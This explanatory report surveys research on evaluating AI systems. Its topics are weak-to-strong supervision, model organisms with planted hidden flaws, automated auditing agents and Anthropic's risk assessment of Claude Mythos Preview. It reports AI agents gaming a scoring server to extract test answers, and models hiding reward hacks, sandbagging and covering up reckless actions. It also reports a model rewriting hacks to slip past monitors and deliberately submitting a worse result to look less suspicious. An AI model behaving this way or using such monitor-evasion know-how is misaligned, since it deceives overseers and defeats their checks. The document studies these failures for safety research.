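If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 31%. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability without correct labels by searching for the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the student's predictions. The student then trains on the combined probabilities. This can correct a supervisor's systematic mistakes, but only where the student's initial predictions don't share them.

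The researchers next applied two of the best methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the human result was about half that. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for that task.

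The methods have not yet shown a benefit on a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though a better way of eliciting them might help. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the top methods, and its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work at that scale. In a later Anthropic experiment, a method that agents had found for reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, but that was a different task from learning from a weak supervisor.

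The agents also gamed the measure in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and chose it without using the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, since some models' programs were correct more often.
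- Agents trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents extracted test answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the PGR rose.

The last trick could reveal any test answer with one extra submission. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified entries in which they found cheating and used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game.

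Even without cheating, the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so the 0.97 partly reflects that selection. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence of a real improvement, because the agents had developed the method on a different task. The drop to 0.47 on code shows that a method that works well on one task can do much worse on another.

### Telling a model how reliable its evaluator is

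Another approach is meant to stop a student from learning its supervisor's systematic mistakes as if they were correct. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to every training example. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator. When using the model, developers tell it that a very strict or unbiased evaluator will judge its answer, even though no such evaluator took part in training.

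In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and a 7-billion-parameter model classified it as right or wrong. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points (between 0.5 and 1.5) for accepting one. The model received a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told it that the evaluator could not be swayed.

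| Condition | Rate of wrongly accepting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% |
| Training without descriptions | 47.9% |
| Training with descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% |
| Training with correct descriptions | 21.6% |

The last figure is an average over nine runs that varied widely (a standard deviation of 15.8 points). Three runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree with the user. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six would have averaged about 9%, meaning the method either worked well or hardly at all. A developer with an answer key can discard the failed runs, but might not know which runs had failed on a task that nobody can check.

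The setting was also easier than the problem it represents. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it, so some of the training already favoured honesty. If people never notice a certain kind of error, their feedback never favours reporting it. A model might then take "a perfect evaluator" to mean one that concludes whatever people imagine a perfect evaluator would.

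In a second experiment, the team trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels describing the slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as a proof of concept and warn that the judge may have favoured text from the closely related model that wrote the training articles.

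### Validating a training proxy

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues explain why this is a problem by distinguishing the true task, which the developer wants a system to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that learns to predict those results may have learned what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass the tests. The developer cannot measure which has happened without a way to judge the experiments the system designs.

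The PGR has the same limitation, because computing it requires correct labels both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Researchers have also relied on known answers to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The agents in the 2026 experiment received a new score after every submission, but nobody could calculate these scores for a task that people cannot judge.

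Some people expect that training models on a wider range of checkable tasks will eventually give them good judgement on tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already do well at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. But people can usually tell good writing from bad and have given models direct feedback on it, so this success is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

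Developers can make the experiments more realistic by withholding known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or research finished too recently for the model to have learned the result. If a method that starts from non-expert labels fails to match expert judgement, developers have good reason not to trust it on tasks that experts cannot judge. If it succeeds, they still have to assume that moving to those tasks is similar to moving from non-expert labels to expert judgement. The chess models' results show that a method can stop working at an untested level of difficulty.

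A theory that predicts when generalisation succeeds could justify that assumption. Existing theory mostly concerns very simple models, and researchers have not yet agreed on a single explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier accounts that credit the student's greater capacity, stronger restrictions on what it can learn, or stopping its training early. It then studies students without any of these advantages. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) extends the theory to a small two-layer network. With plenty of data, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could undo the improvement.

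Theory has also clarified which supervisors are useful. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) found that, in linear regression, a student can filter out much of its supervisor's random error, but the supervisor's blind spots limit how well the student can do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) showed that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, because students differ in which errors they pick up. A developer therefore cannot choose a supervisor by accuracy alone. These results help explain the experiments, but a developer cannot yet use them to predict whether a particular language model will judge twenty-year forecasts correctly after training on one-year forecasts.

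The other way is to check some of the evaluator's verdicts on the true task with scalable oversight. If debate is too slow and expensive to run on every output, a developer could still run it on a few hundred and use the results to decide whether to trust a cheaper evaluator on the rest. This is closer to practical use than a predictive theory, because developers can already run debates and similar procedures. But the check is only as reliable as the procedure used. When a debate agrees with the evaluator, both may have missed the same errors, because AI judges often share blind spots.

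Spot checks are especially difficult when judging whether a system is safe, because the answer depends on many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors may be related. If ten studies suggest that a system is safe and each has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their errors are independent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%, even if a debate had correctly confirmed every other step in each study.

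## Training and testing evaluators on systems known to be misaligned

Developers can measure an evaluator's detection rate only on systems already known to be misaligned. If an ordinary model passes an audit, the developer can't tell whether the audit works, because the model may have had no flaws to find. Researchers therefore train flaws into models on purpose. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists experiment on. The models that answered falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared are one example.

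In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to hack its reward, that is, to earn a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests.

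All four teams examined the same model, so their success gives little idea of how often people would find other flaws. A team also cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise any number of times, and built 56 models for it to examine. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and each has one of 14 flaws, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

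The team planted each of 14 flaws in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model of the same name had shown the flaw. Many of the models then revealed their flaw when asked, so the team trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. It trained some models only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the flaw, and others with an added penalty for answers that revealed it. Adding the penalty worked better. The team made one model for each combination of flaw, planting method and concealment method, for a total of 56.

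The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questions a target model, then names ten possible flaws, and succeeds if any of them is right. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

In the basic version, the agent could only chat with the target. Other versions gave it one extra tool. Three of these tools made the target produce text it would not normally write in a chat. The agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue a text outside any conversation. In the batch version of each tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

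| What the investigator could use | Flaws identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three text tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a batch tool for choosing the first words | 51.6% |
| Chat and a batch tool for writing user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a batch tool for continuing texts | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

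White-box tools helped only with some models. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and learned to conceal it only by imitation, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone on models whose training had penalised confessions.

One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, did help expose a model that was biased against regulating AI. The agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. But the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement may be smaller on other models. Two of the batch tools also found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts.

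The figures are not full detection rates, because the investigator knew that every model had a flaw and could make ten guesses, at least some of which would usually be wrong. The experiment does not measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that has none, and without that rate a developer cannot work out how much evidence a pass provides that a model is sound.

### When evidence does not lead to the answer

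Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence when tested alone but still fail to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic tool for continuing texts, the agent never used it. The batch version of this tool reliably revealed certain flaws in the models trained on documents, but agents with the basic version found those flaws only about 15% of the time. When agents could choose the first words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

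A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read summaries of an earlier audit questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 flaws. The honesty tool was worse, because it often made models report faults they did not have.

Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The audit summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. An autoencoder found features in it related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw.

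These results affect how developers should interpret the experiments on probes and anomaly detectors. Those experiments measure how well a tool separates true statements from false ones, or good answers from faulty ones, when somebody already knows what to look for. In an audit, somebody has to think of the right hypothesis first. The team says the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Training an evaluator against an improving opponent

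Known flaws can also serve as training data for an evaluator, but a fixed collection of flaws goes out of date if the system keeps improving. One proposal is to train the evaluator and the system together. People supply a fixed set of good examples, the system's outputs count as bad examples, and the evaluator learns to tell the two apart. The system learns to produce outputs that the evaluator mistakes for good ones, so the supply of bad examples grows and becomes subtler.

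Similar methods have worked elsewhere. Image generators have been trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained against earlier versions of its opponents as well as current ones, so that it could still beat old tactics. The league would likewise train the evaluator against earlier and current versions of the system. It would also give the evaluator advantages over the system, such as training against simulated future versions of it. Developers could also search for inputs that the evaluator scores far too highly and add them to the bad examples.

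The evaluator needs these advantages because the proposal assumes that the evaluator must never fall behind the system. If the system gets even slightly ahead, it could learn to avoid detection and stay ahead. If the evaluator has a 99% chance of keeping its lead in each round of training, independently of the other rounds, its chance of keeping the lead for 100 rounds is only 37%.

The proposal also assumes that the system's outputs really are bad. Suppose the evaluator sees equal numbers of human examples and system outputs. If a certain kind of output makes up a share a of the human examples and a share b of the system's outputs, the evaluator does best in training by giving that kind a probability of being good of

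a / (a + b)

Suppose a sound method of proof appears in 2% of the human examples and 8% of the system's outputs. The evaluator learns to give proofs that use it a 20% chance of being good, although all of them are sound. As the system improves at its task, the league labels more of its good work as bad. Experts could correct the labels, but on hard-to-supervise tasks their corrections would contain systematic errors.

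Model organisms reduce this problem because their trainers know which flaw they planted, though they don't know what else the models learned in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models sometimes wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. A scan found this in 20.3% of the investigator's transcripts, almost all from models whose training had penalised confessions. The cause was that about 11% of the training examples mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the model's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An evaluator trained on the original models could have scored well by recognising this behaviour, without learning anything about the planted flaws.

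The last assumption is that an evaluator trained to recognise known failures will also recognise new ones. The rules of StarCraft settle who won, and people can see whether a generated picture looks wrong. A biased twenty-year forecast has no such check, so a new kind of failure might go unnoticed and never enter the training data. The 56 models provide an indirect test of the assumption. The team tuned its tools only on models that had learned concealment by imitation, and several tools that helped with some of those models did harm on models whose training had penalised confessions. These tools are not trained evaluators, but the result is a reason not to assume that success carries over to systems that hide their flaws in a new way.

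### Deciding whether to use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies such evidence to a real decision. It assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview's misaligned actions will contribute to serious harm later, mainly through the model's work inside the company. For example, the model could weaken safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison those models' training data. Anthropic claims that this risk is very low because the model is unlikely to attempt such things, and because monitoring and security would probably stop or reveal many of the attempts it made.

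| Evidence | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Wide use revealed no dangerous goals held consistently across situations | The jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases |
| Monitoring of training | Monitors caught about 90% of realistic reward hacks | Some misalignment may leave no sign in the training data |
| Tests of covert ability | In one test with long written reasoning, the model completed a hidden task unnoticed 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models | The model may have done badly on purpose |
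| Audits and internal use | The model sometimes took reckless actions to get past obstacles, but showed no hidden goal | Rare triggers may not have come up |
| Monitoring of use | Monitors caught most simulated attacks | The best attack strategy a human tester devised almost always escaped |

The training monitors missed some reward hacks, including one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. This kind of error is the most concerning for a developer who cannot check the answers. Anthropic also let Mythos Preview rewrite reward hacks to make them less noticeable. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the hacks below the level that would count as a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

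In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed an early version of the model for 24 hours before releasing it for wide use inside the company. This was its first such review. The version passed, but the review had missed a fault that appeared during internal work, when early versions took reckless actions and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk the model posed when it first used it internally. It then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, and all the severe incidents it knows of involved earlier versions.

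Anthropic's monitors found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. The true rate may be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted sabotage would probably do so more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. If the model attacks with probability 1/n at each of n opportunities, the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it makes no attack about 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. Anthropic points out that "none or several" is more likely than exactly one, but if the model attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks exactly once. The argument is stronger at higher attack rates. With an average of three attacks, a model that attacks at all does so more than once 84% of the time.

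#### A flaw that the audit missed

Anthropic has tested its audits on model organisms. The table shows the earlier studies it describes.

| Flawed models | Result |
|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned | Human investigators found the flaw and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways | An automated audit identified 7 of the 10 |
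| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 trained to be subtly misaligned | An automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic | A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two good models |

Only the trainers in the first study worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find. One of the three failures with Sonnet 3.5 involved a model that quietly did poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In the Sonnet 4 study, reviewers also found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models, so even systems meant to be good can be uncertain test cases.

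The audit failed in the latest exercise. Anthropic had trained a model to put errors into code only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic had not trained it to deny this or hide it in other ways, but an auditor who never gave the model a shared file over several sessions would not have seen the errors.

Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in tests and current use. If Mythos Preview had the same flaw, it would do no harm until people inside the company used the model in a way that triggered it, for example with a new tool. This is a fair reply about present use, but it makes the acceptance decision depend on how people work with the model, which can change quickly. More reassuringly, the monitors for ordinary use detected the misaligned model's harmful behaviour,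 and the training monitors detected the data used to produce it.

Anthropic counts four exercises, probably leaving out the one that used instructions instead of training. Even if they were a random sample of possible flaws, three successes in four would be compatible with any detection rate from 19% to 99% (a 95% interval). In the earlier example, where 10% of systems are misaligned and the evaluator fails 5% of good ones, the probability that a system that passes is misaligned could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8.7%. The exercises are useful for finding weaknesses in an audit, but there are far too few of them to calculate how likely a system that passes is to be misaligned.

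#### Keeping the tests separate from the training

An audit loses its value if the model has learned to pass it. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview directly against its audits or monitors, and excluded its public test sets from the training data. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simpler test that reproduces the problem and use it to try out remedies. They take the data for the remedy from a third source. The aim is to keep the original audit as a fresh test of whether the remedy works in general.

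The separation cannot be complete, because Anthropic acts on what its audits and monitors find, and this indirectly influences training. A developer who changes a model until an audit finds nothing is partly selecting for faults the audit cannot detect. Using a separate test for the remedies should reduce this pressure. It also helps that the most serious incidents were discovered during real work, and that Anthropic did not copy those situations when it built the new training tasks.

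In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the model's written reasoning. Training could have rewarded the model for keeping certain things out of this reasoning, which monitors rely on. The affected episodes came from office tasks, the use of graphical computer programs and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic does not know how much effect the error had, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. The same error occurred in training the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's comparisons of the two models may not reveal its effect.

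Anthropic thinks there is a low risk that the model has merely learned to pass its tests. It is moderately confident that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but says it is less confident than it was about earlier models. It gives no probabilities, so readers cannot work out how moderate confidence in each part of the argument leads to a very low overall risk.

### What ten passed tests are worth

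The overall risk depends on whether the pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a good system always passes a test and a misaligned system passes it half the time. A pass is then twice as likely from a good system, so its likelihood ratio is 2. If a system passes ten such tests and the results are independent, the ratios multiply to 2^10, or 1,024. If the system had a 10% probability of being misaligned before the tests, that probability would fall to about one in 9,000.

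Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption, for example that the system cannot tell it is being tested. If the assumption is false, a misaligned system passes all of them. With a probability s that it is false, the likelihood ratio of n passes is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/2ⁿ)

| Tests passed | Independent tests | 10% chance that a shared assumption fails | 1% chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
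| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10.0 | 100 |

A 10% chance that the assumption fails cuts the likelihood ratio from ten passes from 1,024 to about 10, which leaves the probability of misalignment at about one in 90 instead of one in 9,000. Another ten tests of the same kind would add almost nothing. If checking the assumption lowers the chance that it fails from 10% to 1%, the ten existing passes become about nine times as strong as evidence.

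The same arithmetic applies to the studies behind a safety assessment, whose errors Bowkis and colleagues expect to be related. The studies may share methods or reviewers' biases, or may be done by AI researchers with the same weights and training data, and comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal the connection. For example, suppose two independent studies each mislead half the time, and a third misleads exactly when the first two are both right or both misleading. Any two of the three are independent, but all three mislead together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all their errors were unrelated.

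The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a method from safety engineering to map which pieces of evidence depend on which others, though developers can map only the dependencies they have recognised.

In the Mythos Preview decision, the most important shared assumption is that the model is bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic relies on it to argue both that the audits would have exposed a hidden goal and that monitors would notice sabotage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would attempt sabotage, and a 10% chance that an attempt would escape the monitors. If the two are independent, the chance of undetected sabotage is 1%. If only a model that is good at keeping secrets would attempt sabotage or escape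 the monitors, the chance could be as high as 10%.

Anthropic was right to test the assumption directly. Mythos Preview could not reliably keep a password secret in long conversations and rarely completed hidden tasks without being noticed. But a misaligned model would have reason to do badly in such tests. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model did so on purpose, partly because it would have had to choose believable scores without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. In one test of its research ability, though, the model had several unfairly good results to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. This single transcript does not disprove the assumption, but it makes a very low chance of failure harder to justify.

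Some of the evidence depends less on secrecy. The training tasks that Anthropic reviewed did not seem to reward seeking power, which would count in the model's favour even if it were good at hiding its aims. The monitors also caught the latest model organism, which the audit missed, so the two methods do not miss all the same flaws.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on model organisms is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, and there is reason to expect planted flaws to be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The method of planting can also leave clues. With the batch tool for continuing texts, the investigator found over 80% of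 the flaws in models trained on documents, presumably because the models continued a text in the style of those documents. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In other respects, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Trainers choose flaws that are hard to detect, and often train the model to conceal them. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to conceal its flaws unless it happens to reward concealment. Mythos Preview usually took its reckless actions openly, and people noticed them in ordinary work. Anthropic also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models with subtle misalignment or consistent bad aims. But it tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, and has limited confidence that the finding applies to a much more capable model.

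The detection rate for planted flaws can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones. Developers can still learn how much the planted rate varies between models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is more like future systems, and recommend testing on many kinds of models. The lower figure is safer to use for a high-stakes acceptance decision, but even that may be too high for a system that hides its flaws in a new way.

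Developers could also keep versions of their models in which they have found faults that arose naturally. The early versions of Mythos Preview are an obvious choice, because a new audit method should at least find the recklessness that the 24-hour review missed. But such a collection contains only faults that somebody has noticed, so a detection rate measured on it will probably overstate how often the method finds faults that nobody has noticed.
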